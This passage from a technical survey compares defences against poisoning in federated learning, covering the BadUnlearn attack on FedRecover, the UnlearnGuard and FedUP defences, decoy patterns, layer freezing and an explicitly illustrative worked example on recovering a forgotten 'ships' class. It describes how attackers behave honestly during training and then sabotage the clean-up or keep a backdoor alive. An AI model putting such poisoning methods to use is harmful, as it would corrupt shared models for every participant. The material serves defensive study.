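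The experiments used handwritten digits and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The server removed those 20, but a fifth of the remaining 80 then attacked the clean-up. The table shows error rates:

| Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | FedRecover, no attack on clean-up | FedRecover under BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard under BadUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 23% | 5% | 24% | 6% to 7% |
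| Median | 41% | 11% | 39% | 9% to 14% |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 15% | 23% | 6% to 14% |

Under BadUnlearn, the recovered model was about as bad as the poisoned one. With plain averaging, the attack also kept a backdoor working 98% of the time after the clean-up.

UnlearnGuard, Wang and colleagues' defence, estimates updates from stored history as FedRecover does, but checks each estimate against the same client's recent stored updates. The first version accepts an estimate if it is no farther from those updates than those updates are from one another. Otherwise, the server asks the client for a real update. Because the hidden attackers behaved honestly during training, their stored updates are more reliable than the ones they send during the clean-up.

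The second version checks direction and had the lower error rates in the table. Its published condition seems to contain a mistake, because it sets an upper limit on how similar an estimate may be to the stored updates, so an estimate pointing the opposite way would pass. The good results may come mostly from the server rarely requesting anything from clients after the first few rounds.

UnlearnGuard needed up to 200 gigabytes of history for this simple task. The experiments covered untargeted attacks and backdoors, so we don't know how well UnlearnGuard would protect the repair of a single class. *FedUP* proposes a minimum number of rounds between clean-ups to stop attackers from triggering them repeatedly.

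### When the server removes the wrong client

If the server mistakes the only client with data for a class for an attacker, the clean-up can make the model forget that class completely. *FedUP* reports a test in which the server wrongly removed one honest client. In a non-IID federation of 20 clients, nine of them malicious, accuracy on that client's data fell from 87% to 82% and overall accuracy fell from 75% to 73%. The damage was small, probably because other honest clients had similar data.

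A client that alone holds a class would probably fare much worse. Its weights differ most from the average where it has contributed something unique, so FedUP would tend to delete those weights, and no remaining client could restore them. FedRecover would rebuild the model without training it on the class. A rollback would at least bring the class back for a while, until training without that client gradually weakened it.

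The server can reduce this risk by keeping the current model and a good checkpoint until it has tested the repaired model on every class. If the repair lowers recall on a class, the accused client may have been the main source of training examples for that class.

### Making the loss harder to cause

*Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024) describes a preventive defence against attacks that hide a faint pattern in the training data and later use it to make the model fail on a task. The learner also trains on a visible random pattern, a decoy meant to overpower the hidden one. This doesn't require identifying the poisoned examples or the task the attacker has chosen. The defence made several replay-based learners more robust on variants of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

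These were single learners, and the attack was a backdoor. A decoy pattern wouldn't obviously help against malicious clients who relabel ordinary ships, because the model then fails even on images that contain no pattern.

Freezing part of the model may be more widely useful. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, keeping the bottom layers fixed raised accuracy on old questions from 11% to 44%, while other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22%. A federated server could enforce this by ignoring clients' changes to those layers. The model would then adapt less easily to new tasks, and an attacker could still damage the remaining layers.

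### A worked example

Suppose 20 clients train an image classifier, and three of them have pictures of ships. At round 120, a malicious client makes the model forget ships, and recall on them falls from 84% to 15%. The server detects the drop at round 150. By then, the honest clients' training has raised average recall on the other classes from 76% to 80%. The server identifies the malicious client and excludes it.

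All figures in this example are illustrative, including the results in the table:

| Remedy | Recall on ships | Recall on other classes | Rounds of client work | What the server discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15% | 80% | 0 | Nothing |
| Roll back to round 119 | 84% | 76% | 0, then 31 to catch up | All learning since round 119 |
| Replay stored ships | 78% | 79% | 5 | Almost nothing, including other traces of the attack |
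| Distil ships from round 119 | 74% | 79% | 5 | Almost nothing, including other traces of the attack |
| Unlearn with FedRecover | 82% | 79% | 18 | Everything the malicious client contributed |
| Unlearn with FedUP | 70% | 78% | 4 | About 5% of the weights in the main layers |

Replay and distillation give the best results for the resources they use if forgetting ships is the model's only problem. If the attacker may also have planted a backdoor, FedRecover is safer, but only if the server has kept every update. For a model with 11 million weights, storing every update would take about 132 gigabytes, compared with 6.6 gigabytes for the global models alone.

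The choice changes if the three holders left at round 140. Replay is then impossible unless the server kept pictures of ships. FedUP can remove the attacker's influence, but no remaining client can retrain the model on ships. FedRecover can still use the holders' stored updates, though it can't get real updates from them to correct its estimates. A rollback restores recall on ships immediately, but recall will probably fall again as training continues.

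Distillation is probably the best option in that case, if suitable pictures are available, such as unlabelled ones from a public collection. The server can use the checkpoint from round 119 to teach ships to the model from round 150, and then test the model on ships and the other classes. If recall on ships falls again with the attacker gone, ordinary training is eroding the class, and the server will have to repeat the distillation regularly.
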